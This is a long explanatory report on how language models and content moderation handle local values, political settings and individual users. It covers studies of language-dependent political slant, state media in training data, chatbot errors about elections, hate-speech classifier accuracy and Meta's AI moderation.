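A model gets a better alignment score the closer its answers are to the national average. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to predict how Jordanians will answer a survey, because the model should then give Jordanian answers, even ones the researcher dislikes. It is much less obvious that a model should match the national average when it gives advice.

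There is a serious case for models following local values. Any advice about a family dispute relies on some values, and a model that doesn't adapt gives people in Jakarta advice based on values that nobody there chose. They may not notice because, as Barkin points out, a chatbot replies in their own language and sounds sympathetic, whereas people watching a foreign film know it is foreign and interpret it accordingly. Tao and colleagues worry that people who write with these models will express views they don't hold, and that small effects could gradually change a whole culture. The advice may also be impractical, for example if it suggests cutting off relatives to someone who depends on them for housing or childcare.

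People often ask for advice because they disagree with those around them. In one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a woman writes that she does not want to give up her career, though her husband and both families expect her to do so six months after the wedding. In another, someone has had severe anxiety for almost a year and a doctor has recommended a therapist, but the family says that going would bring shame. If most people in the country sided with the families, a model that mirrored the majority would tell the woman to resign and the patient not to see the therapist, and both answers would count as successes in an alignment score.

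Majority opinion is evidence of what people believe, not of what is right. A national average may not describe many people's views. If half a country thinks divorce is always acceptable and half thinks it never is, the average is a middle position that nobody holds. Values also change, and Daryani and colleagues warn that a model that treats them as fixed can make a people's views at one time look like their permanent nature.

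Johnson (2026) argues in her thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, that evaluations should describe the range of values a system expresses without prescribing which ones it ought to have. That would at least stop tests from rewarding conformity to an average, but a developer would still have to decide what the chatbot tells the woman who wants to keep her job.

Knowing local values is different from agreeing with them. A good adviser who knew the woman's country could tell her what rights she has, how the families are likely to react and which relative might mediate, and then help her keep her career. The adviser would need a lot of local knowledge but wouldn't have to share the majority's view of married women. Barkin's friend could likewise have received suggestions for reaching a consensus, with cutting off contact as a last resort. A model can follow local custom when little is at stake and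 the user has expressed no preference, for example in deciding how formally to address a professor.

Helping users get what they want puts the individual ahead of the family, which a critic could fairly call a Western priority. It is still easier to defend than mirroring the majority view, because users who want to put family first can say so and get help with that. A model that always mirrored the majority view would not help users who disagree with it.

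## How do language models handle different political settings?

Good advice about a career or a family dispute may depend on the law as well as on local values. A political setting includes which law applies, who holds power, which institutions people trust and why, what is in dispute, and what is dangerous to say. Local writers seldom explain these things, and where criticism can lead to prison, they may avoid criticizing or do it in code. Zaghouani notes that the same political phrase can be a call to action, satire or coded dissent, depending on local conventions. The ordinary Arabic term *shura*, usually translated as "consultation", implies a religious and communal authority that "deliberation" lacks in Western theory. A program trained on English parliamentary debates will probably misread arguments that rely on *shura*.

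*When AI is Fluent in Data but Illiterate in Context*, by the researcher reamby, describes a survey in the Democratic Republic of Congo about AI and other new technologies. Reamby collected 191 responses and asked ChatGPT to identify the themes. ChatGPT named "Misinformation Resistance" as the main theme for the questions about benefits and harms, but only one respondent mentioned misinformation, in a one-word answer. The most common worry was job loss, and some people doubted that the authorities would regulate the technology properly. Reamby considers such distrust reasonable after colonial rule, foreign exploitation and repeated conflict. An aid organisation that believed ChatGPT's label might have paid for a fact-checking campaign and done nothing about jobs or regulation.

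This is one person's account of one analysis, and ChatGPT may have summarised the answers badly for reasons unrelated to Congo. It illustrates how a model could mistake a political judgement for a problem with people's information, but it can't show how often that happens.

### Does "neutral" mean the same in every language?

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's neutral writing on political topics changes with the language of the prompt. The study covered 14 topics, such as immigration, democracy and public transport, in 16 languages, using 11 models from nine developers in five countries. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it, and ten in response to neutral requests, for a total of about 74,000 passages.

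Software then turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its content. For each combination, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the 20 argued passages and used it to place the ten neutral passages on a scale from "against" to "for". The neutral point is the average position of those ten. For example, the researchers compared a model's neutral Thai passages on immigration only with the same model's Thai arguments on immigration.

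This design avoids having to define left and right in 16 languages, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If a model's neutral point on immigration is closer to "for" in Thai than in English, its neutral text may be more favourable in Thai, or that text may be much the same in both languages while the arguments for and against differ.

Language-related terms explained 62% of the systematic variation in neutral points, topic explained 26% and model-related terms explained 12%. Almost all of the language share came from combinations of language and topic, so no language was consistently more conservative across topics. The models had similar patterns, with the average of ten models predicting the pattern of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. This suggests that switching to another company's chatbot would not remove the effect.

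The systematic part is only 12% of all the variation, however, so language accounts for about 7% of the total and the choice of model for between 1% and 2%. The other 88% is variation among passages that the same model wrote in the same language and on the same topic, in response to differently worded prompts. The researchers attribute this variation to the wording because it hardly changed when they removed the randomness from the models' writing. Some of it may also be measurement error, since the classifier's scores on single passages had a correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings, compared with 0.64 between two human raters.

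Another difficulty is that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases in the prompts once, and all 11 models received the same translations. A slightly slanted Thai word would push every model in the same direction and look like a shared effect of Thai. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers swapped one synonym for another within a language. This moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. Translation probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it could explain a good part of it.

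The researchers found no evidence that the models were adapting to the opinions of each language's speakers. The pattern matched survey measures of cultural values no better than chance.

In a separate test, another model compared the passages for and against each position and judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. Most uneven pairs favoured the "for" side, and the models refused to argue against a position about three times as often as they refused to argue for it.

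### From state media to chatbot

Answers may change with the language partly because governments control much more of the political text in some languages than in others. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence for China in *State media control influences large language models*. They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set drawn largely from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with these articles.

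They found matches for 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3% to 24% for documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who removed state media by web address would miss most of this text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found a state media share of only 0.2% for Chinese, but it counted by web address and so left out copies on other sites.

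Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by further training copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open model originally trained on little Chinese text. One copy trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about similar topics from similar dates, and a third on other Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy's answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

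The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time.

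The last test covered 37 countries that each have over 70% of the world's speakers of one language. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries may write differently about their governments for other reasons. Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated the test on current models and the pattern held, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

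State-controlled outlets also make up a growing share of the state media in English-language training data. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, they produced 39% of state media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025, with independent public broadcasters producing the rest. The recent jump occurred mainly because independent publishers blocked the crawlers. These figures use 2025 judgements of which outlets are independent for every year, but with 2022 judgements the share still rises from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the effect on most answers is probably small.

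### Whose territory?

The effect of language is easy to see in territorial disputes, because the claimants often speak different languages. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2024) tested models on such disputes in *This land is Your, My land*. Amayuelas and colleagues report that the models' multiple-choice answers flipped depending on the language of the question. People on opposing sides could therefore get opposite answers from the same chatbot about who owns a territory. A better answer in any language would explain who claims the territory, who controls it and which claim other countries recognise. On Crimea, for example, Russian state media emphasise control on the ground, while Ukrainian state media emphasise international law.

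Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so state media can influence their answers without being in their training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested this on disputed territories and found that giving a model a country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for English-language outlets, which governments aim at foreigners. In a test reported in News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), four chatbots cited state-controlled sources in 35% of their answers about foreign policy.

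The developer's location may also matter. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2026) prompted models in six languages. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, Buyl and colleagues found ideological differences between models from different regions as well as between languages.

### Getting voting rules wrong

Questions about voting procedures usually have one correct answer, so errors are easier to count. Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek before Sri Lanka's local elections. AfricTivistes' *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions* covers five chatbots and Senegal's 2024 legislative elections. The think tank Demos tested five services before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, and Local Government Lawyer reported the results.

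| Election | Language | Answers partly or wholly wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, 2025 | Sinhala | 28 |
| Sri Lanka, 2025 | English | 28 |
| Sri Lanka, 2025 | Tamil | 36 |
| Senegal, 2024 | French | 41 |
| Senegal, 2024 | Wolof | 47 |
| Scotland, 2026 | English | 34 |

The Sri Lankan figures include answers that were correct but incomplete. False or misleading answers alone made up 17% of the answers in Sinhala and 22% in both English and Tamil. With 64 answers per language, that is a difference of three answers. In Senegal, the difference between French and Wolof is about four answers out of 70. These tests are good evidence that chatbots make many mistakes about elections, but weak evidence that they make more in one language than another.

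The choice of chatbot made a bigger difference in Sri Lanka, where 10% of Gemini's answers and 35% of DeepSeek's were false or misleading. All four chatbots gave out-of-date information about candidates, when the Election Commission's website had no current list. When asked in Tamil how to register, all four said that voters could do so at regional offices, which was not possible for this election.

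Chatbots can give poor answers even in languages with plenty of text online. *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, also by Democracy Reporting International, cites an earlier test on the 2024 European elections in which chatbots did worst in Portuguese and Turkish, two such languages.

Robinson reports in *A Scottish Post* that researchers in the Demos test asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika 75 questions each about three constituencies on 27 March 2026. The errors included a wrong election date, an invented candidate and wrong information about whether voters needed identification. Voters in Scotland have to show photo ID at elections to the UK Parliament but not the Scottish Parliament, so the rule depends on the election as well as the place.

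Chatbots also make mistakes about American elections. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six recent models and found that 12% of answers could have seriously misled voters, while another 16% were accurate but left out important information. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. These figures can't fairly be compared directly with those from Sri Lanka or Senegal, because the questions were different and the models were newer. A fair comparison would ask the same models matching questions about several countries in the same week.

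Chatbots can also give poor advice on whom to vote for. AFP's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reports that the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before the October 2025 national election. In more than half of the cases, the chatbots recommended one of the same two parties, one on the left and the other on the far right. The authority said this often happened regardless of what the user had asked.

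### The same budget for Spain and Germany

A model may also make little use of political context in the prompt. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas, six times each for Spain and Germany. The prompts described each country's problems. Spain's included high youth unemployment and underfunded long-term care, and Germany's included the integration of more than two million refugees and the cost of changing its energy supply.

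GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced almost identical budgets for Spain and Germany. Grok allocated 3.4% to migration in Spain and 4.8% in Germany. Claude adapted the most, allocating 25.6% to pensions and 22.4% to health in Spain, and 19.7% to pensions and 25.7% to health in Germany.

Similar budgets for Spain and Germany are not necessarily wrong, since the two countries' actual social spending has a broadly similar structure. But none of the models came close to that structure, which is a bigger problem. Pensions take up 40% to 45% of European social spending, while the models gave them an average of 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany. GPT-4o gave them about 8% in both. A government could not simply adopt such a budget, because people have paid into their pensions for decades and have a legal right to them. The models also gave housing about four times its actual share, perhaps because people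 write more about housing crises than about routine pension payments.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, which are missing from the reference figures. The researchers asked the models for a proposal, and an expert might reasonably propose something other than the current budget. The study's significance tests also look unreliable, though the averages do not depend on them. The researchers report a value of 555 for a statistic that cannot exceed 36 when comparing two groups of six runs, so they seem to have counted each subcategory of spending as a separate observation.

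### Missing data or deliberate choices?

These failures have two main explanations. The training data may lack the relevant facts or contain mostly one government's version of them. Or developers may have chosen how the model should behave, perhaps under government pressure.

The argument that training data, rather than a developer's choice, shapes a model's political answers is strongest when the same model gives different answers in different languages. A developer could train a model to praise China's government only in Chinese, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to do so. The experiment with Llama 2 shows that scripted news can produce this effect without any instruction to praise the government, although Waight and colleagues don't know how closely their experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

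The behaviour of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, is harder to explain by Chinese-language data alone. Messing found that it was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both Chinese and English, and that some of its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". This could result from deliberate training or government control. But the model may simply have learned from more Chinese text, and in the Llama experiment the effect of scripted news spread to other languages. If tests in English showed the same slant before the stage where developers shape the model's behaviour as after it, the training text would be the more likely cause.

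Refusals are easier to trace to developers. Gemini declined to answer questions about Germany's election in early 2025 but answered every question when Democracy Reporting International tested it on Sri Lanka that April. Google may have changed its policy or applied it differently in the two countries. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Copilot's safeguards for the 2024 elections worked significantly better in English than in German or Dutch.

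When a chatbot's answers change soon after a complaint, that also suggests a decision by the developer. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, tested chatbots on two German state elections held on 1 September 2024 and reported its findings to the companies. When it tested the chatbots on a third state election three weeks later, only Microsoft's answers had changed.

Developers also choose where to fill gaps in the data. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now gets American registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials. In a country without such an arrangement, ChatGPT's answers to voters depend on what it has learned or can find online.

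The two explanations overlap when a government creates the gap in the data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filter Russian-language text on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses dissent from the official view, which then looks like a consensus. Filtering reduces the propaganda in the training data, but it can't add what Russians would have written if it had been safe.

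## What happens when automated moderation misses local context?

Social media companies use software to help decide which posts to remove. A phrase that is harmless in one country can be a call to violence in another, and software that lacks local context both removes lawful speech and leaves incitement online.

### From post to decision

Like a spam filter, a moderation classifier learns from labelled examples. It gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the post is to be, say, hateful. The platform sets thresholds for acting on the score, so it might remove posts above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer and leave the rest up. Lower thresholds catch more hate but also flag more harmless posts.

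A classifier whose only input is the text gives identical posts identical scores. A gay man who uses a slur about himself as a joke gets the same score as a stranger who posts it to insult him. Sarcastic praise looks like sincere praise, and a word that is friendly in one dialect and rude in another gets the same score in both. Events can also change what a word means. A classifier trained before Kenyans turned *madoadoa* ("spots") into a term of hatred could not have learned the new meaning.

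Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) found such problems in *HATEDAY* when they looked at harmless tweets with high scores. In one, the writer asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans", mentioning hate speech without endorsing it. Another was a reply about illegal migrants that nobody could judge without seeing the conversation. Platforms can give their own systems more information, including the conversation, the user's history and reports from other users.

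### A rainbow in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country, after years of hate speech against them on Facebook. The company acknowledged in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence. Reuters found the same year that Facebook's software had translated a Burmese post urging readers to kill Muslims into an English sentence about not having a rainbow in Myanmar, so a reviewer or classifier working from the English would have found nothing to remove.

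The opposite error occurred in May 2021, when Instagram hid search results for the hashtag #AlAqsa during clashes at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem. Instagram's owner, Meta, commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, which found that a contractor had put the hashtag on a block list by mistake. The contractor was copying from an American government list that included an armed group, the Al-Aqsa Brigades. Software then applied the block to everyone writing about the mosque.

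Similar complaints continued during the Gaza war. In 2024, users in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia told researchers that platforms often restricted their posts about it (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025, *Content Moderation in the Global South*). To get past the filters, some replaced the Palestinian flag with a watermelon emoji or left the dots off Arabic letters. This evidence comes from the users themselves, and some of the restricted posts may have broken the platforms' rules.

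The two errors can occur side by side. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites AfriHate, a collection of hate-speech data in fifteen African languages. AfriHate's creators noted cases in poorer countries where some hateful posts went unmoderated, while keyword filters removed other posts because of words taken out of context.

### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay, a dataset for measuring how well classifiers work on ordinary posts. They started with all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. They left out retweets and drew twelve random samples of 20,000 tweets each, or 240,000 in all. Eight samples covered one language each: English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Turkish, Arabic and Indonesian. The other four covered countries whose users tweet mainly in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya.

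Three trained annotators labelled each tweet. They counted a tweet as hateful if it attacked or threatened people because of a characteristic such as religion or gender, and as offensive if it was merely insulting or obscene. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common, depending on the language or country.

The researchers measured performance by average precision, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, and recall is the share of all hateful posts that the classifier flags. To calculate average precision, one ranks the posts by score and works down the list:

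AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) · Pₖ

Here Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall after flagging the top k posts. If a ranked list contains two hateful posts, in first and fourth place, precision is 1 at the first and 0.5 at the fourth. Each hateful post adds half of the recall, so the average precision is 75%. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one gets roughly the share of posts that are hateful.

Average precision on HateDay was 9.4%, averaged over all models, languages and countries. The same models scored 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on functional tests, which are short cases written to check specific skills. Anyone who chose a classifier by its results on the usual tests would therefore greatly overestimate its performance.

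Not all of this drop reflects a loss of skill. Most functional test cases are hateful, so a random ranking would score above 50% on them but only about 0.7% on HateDay. The 9.4% also includes some weak models. The best model for each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

The software doesn't consistently work best in the countries where most of its data come from. The last column below divides the best model's score by the share of tweets that are hateful, which is roughly the score a random ranking would get.

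| Country | Hateful tweets (%) | Best model's average precision (%) | Multiple of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7 | 42.9 | 25 |
| Nigeria | 0.3 | 30.9 | 100 |
| United States | 0.5 | 12.3 | 25 |
| Kenya | 0.2 | 9.1 | 45 |

Tonneau and colleagues suggest that how well a model detects hate speech depends on whether its training data cover the groups that people actually attack. In India, 41% of the hate was religious, a type that academic datasets cover well, but in the United States much of it was political, which they cover poorly. Across the twelve samples, performance had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely the types of hate in the training data matched those in the sample, but no clear relationship with the amount of labelled data.

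They also point out that hate is more common in India. The last column suggests that this matters a great deal, because the best models did about equally well in India and the United States relative to a random ranking. The multiples are rough because the shares are rounded, and Kenya's result depends on only 31 hateful tweets.

Nigeria's high score came from a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets. Perspective, a widely used commercial tool that was the best model in the other three countries, scored only 8.6% in Nigeria. This suggests that local training helps, but the comparison somewhat favours the Nigerian classifier because HateDay's labelling guidelines drew on the definition of hate that the classifier's developers had used.

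### Why most flags can be wrong

When hate is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier mostly flags harmless posts. Imagine one that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If p is the share of posts that are hateful, then

share of flags that are right = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.02(1 − p))

With HateDay's figures for India and Kenya, 100,000 posts from each country give these results:

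| | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 1,700 | 200 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 1,360 | 160 |
| Other posts flagged | 1,966 | 1,996 |
| Share of flags that are right | 41% | 7% |

The classifier distinguishes hateful posts from harmless ones equally well in both countries, but in Kenya it flags about 12 harmless posts for every hateful one. To match its ratio in India, it would have to flag only about 0.23% of harmless Kenyan posts instead of 2%. A company that tested it only in India and then removed flagged posts automatically in both countries would remove many more harmless Kenyan posts than it expected.

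Real classifiers perform worse than this invented one. None of the best models in HateDay reached 80% recall with 41% precision, even in India. Many of the false flags were offensive tweets, which often contain the same swear words as hateful tweets but don't attack a protected group. Offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample.

### Newer models and human reviewers

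The language models tested on HateDay were small models from 2024. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) extended the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and added OpenAI's GPT-5.1, without giving it examples to learn from. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate only by wrongly flagging a great many harmless tweets. Leading models have improved since, but a model that sees only the tweet would still not see the conversation around it.

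By Twitter's own definition of hate, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, and 80% of those were still online after five months. Tweets containing violent hate were no more likely to have disappeared than other hateful tweets, and some that openly called for mass violence remained online.

Classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones to remove. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, so human reviewers could start there. In a simulation using the number of moderators Twitter had reported for each language, this approach prevented an average of 24.5% of people's engagement with hateful tweets. English, French and German users got some protection, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". About 1,000 moderators could achieve high protection in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many.

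The study attributes the problem to how companies spend their money rather than to technical limits. For English, preventing 80% of the engagement would cost about 1.3% of annual revenue, well below the maximum British fine of 10%. Doing so for all eight languages together would cost 7.9%, which makes the case weaker. In Arabic, poor detection also adds to the cost, so technical limits and spending are hard to separate.

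### Who reviews the posts?

Adding reviewers helps only if they understand what they are reading. Elswah and colleagues spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organisation. They interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and digital rights experts. They also held focus groups with 25 users and creators in the Maghreb, met 39 language technology experts at roundtables, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

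Of those surveyed, 41% said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The figure was 58% for the Tamil group, 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Kiswahili. About two-thirds of the Tamil users affected thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions. These percentages may not hold for the wider population, because local partner organisations, some of which campaign for digital rights, distributed the survey. Users also seldom learn why a post disappeared, so their explanations are guesses.

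The moderators' accounts better explain how context gets lost. The moderators reviewed 700 to 1,000 items a day. Tunisians judged posts from the Gulf in dialects they knew less well, and Kenyans handled most of the posts from Tanzania. Some moderators received Tamil posts in machine-translated English, with no indication of the original language.

One company representative said the company sometimes used software to translate Quechua into Spanish for review. This practice has the same weakness as the Burmese example. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that translating hateful memes into English before judging them made detection less accurate.

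Some Quechua speakers took advantage of weak moderation by posting things in Quechua that they expected platforms to remove if they were in Spanish. The weak moderation also left them exposed to abuse, and several said that people harassed them for using the language.

### One rulebook or many?

A platform also has to decide whether its rules should vary from place to place. Elswah and colleagues found three approaches:

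| Approach | Platforms | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Meta, X, YouTube | Nearly the same rules for everyone | Misses local forms of abuse |
| Local | TikTok and some others | Some rules vary by region or country | Can stop users from challenging local norms |
| Multi-country | JamiiForums (Tanzania) | Rules and moderators for each country | Hard to run on a large scale |

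Global rules often reflect American concerns, though companies defend them as fairer and harder for governments to manipulate. Tamil users said platforms ignored caste-based harassment because the rules did not mention it. Moderators who tried to apply rules translated from English to Spanish and then to Quechua found that some of the listed insults made no sense, while real Quechua insults were missing.

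TikTok adapts its rules more to each country. Its moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. Kenyans could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but Tanzanians could not. One moderator was told to measure how many centimetres of cleavage were visible. Moderators struggled to remember so many variations, and several could not recall them correctly in interviews.

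The more serious danger is that local rules protect whoever already has power. If a platform removes whatever offends local opinion, a woman in the Gulf cannot use it to protest against the dress code by showing her arms. Posts about gay rights or government policy may disappear for the same reason. An Indian company banned Tamil-language criticism of Periyar, a philosopher widely admired in southern India, but allowed it in other Indian languages, so the ban stopped the people most likely to want to criticise him in Tamil.

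JamiiForums assigns moderators to content from their own countries and relies mainly on people rather than software. Elswah and colleagues consider this promising but doubt that it would work for a platform with many more users than JamiiForums' three million. They also count JamiiForums' compliance with national laws as an advantage. But where those laws restrict criticism of the government, following them carries the same danger as TikTok's approach.

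Platforms can use local knowledge without enforcing local morals. To enforce a single worldwide rule against inciting violence, a platform needs Kenyan reviewers who know what *madoadoa* came to mean, but it doesn't need a Kenyan rule about khat. Moderating posts about dress and drugs is harder because people disagree about the rule itself.

### Meta hands more decisions to language models

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely more on advanced AI for moderation and less on outside contractors. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can understand regional slang and code words. If this is true, the systems could fix many of the problems that Elswah and colleagues found.

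The 98% figure refers to people, not languages. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues describe it as 98% of the languages that people online speak, which would be a much bigger achievement. A company can reach nearly everyone online and still leave out thousands of small languages, and covering a language does not guarantee that the company moderates it well.

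Meta's published results mostly concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. Its AI found twice as much prohibited solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. These offences probably depend less on local politics than incitement does. Meta's announcement has no results for hate speech.

In *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review. Meta wanted to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta said its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. One insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and had too little oversight.

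Without a breakdown by language, Meta's averages could hide poor results in Tamil or Amharic. The Decoder also reports that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions. If a Tunisian moderator misread Gulf slang, the model may learn the same mistake and repeat it far more often than one person could.

There seems to be no published outside test of Meta's system. Aswad and colleagues co-chair the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. They urged the company to publish results for different cultures and conflict zones. According to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board has early, confidential access to the system and will publish a report. Until then, the test of GPT-5.1 on tweets is some guide, but Meta uses different models and has far more information about each post.

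### Where should community notes wait?

Community notes leave more of the judgement to users, who write and rate short corrections. The system favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. Meta adopted community notes in the United States in 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme there, and later asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out if it expanded them.

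The Oversight Board's *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*, published in March 2026, recommends that Meta initially omit countries with any of these features:

- a repressive government and weak civil society, until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities
- a crisis or long-running conflict
- a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks
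- persistent obstacles to internet access, including government shutdowns

Meta should delay the launch where it can't handle the mix of languages, and avoid launching around major elections where its safeguards would be too weak. Translating the word "helpful" may also change what it means to raters.

The Board is concerned about how the system represents disagreement. X's version assumes that a single scale, such as left to right, can describe a society's divisions, and Meta had given the Board no reason to think its own would differ. In a country divided by both party and ethnicity, the scale might capture only party. A false note about an ethnic minority could then win support from members of the ethnic majority in both parties, and the system would treat this as agreement between opposing sides. The Board advises extreme caution in such countries, but not automatic exclusion.

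These recommendations are provisional, because Meta had little data from the American launch and the Board did not assess how well notes work there. But they make launching notes in a country depend on conditions there. Meta's published condition for AI moderation is that a system must consistently do better than its existing methods. That condition could be very easy to meet in Quechua, because people use the language to post content they expect Meta to remove in Spanish.

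## What does a system miss when it knows nothing about the individual user?

Two people who share a language, a culture and a legal system can still need different answers to the same question. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked leading chatbots how someone could lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. One answer was to eat a little less than the body burns, weigh yourself once or twice a week and measure your waist every two weeks. This is sensible advice for most adults who want to lose weight.

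The answer's advice to track weight and cut calories could harm Aisha, one of the study's invented users. She is 17 and has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia, so following it could trigger a relapse. The answer told people with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional, but only after giving the full plan. Stating her country in the prompt would not have helped, because the missing fact was her history of anorexia.

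### Scoring the same answer twice

Kempermann and colleagues measured how much an answer's safety score changes when the judge knows who is asking. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts on four health themes, such as stress, and four money themes, such as debt. Language models turned the posts into general questions without personal details, and the researchers kept six per theme, 48 in all. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

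The researchers also recruited people with a postgraduate degree and self-reported experience in healthcare or financial advice. These professionals wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients faced several risks at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. Each profile contained 14 facts, including income, family situation and health.

OpenAI's o3 model then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once with the profile and once without it. Both times, the criteria were how likely harm was, how serious it would be and how well the answer guarded against it.

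| Topic | Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Money | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Money | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

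For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with every model and on both topics. Testing without information about the user would therefore miss the risk to the people most likely to be harmed.

The size of the drop is doubtful, however. The instructions for scoring with a profile allowed the judge to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with plenty of resources. Up to half of the two-point drop could come from that instruction. The researchers see the consistent pattern across models and topics as some evidence that the judge is reliable, but one judge following one set of instructions would probably be consistent even if it were wrong.

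The study's main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they did not check this single judge against a large set of expert ratings. One of their financial examples shows why this matters. James, a delivery driver with two children, earns $18,000 a year and owes $3,500 on credit cards. He asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance, and the chatbot suggests putting it all in a savings account while he decides. If he inherited $3,500 and left it there for six months at 4%, he would earn $70 in interest, while his card debt at 20% would cost him $350 in interest.

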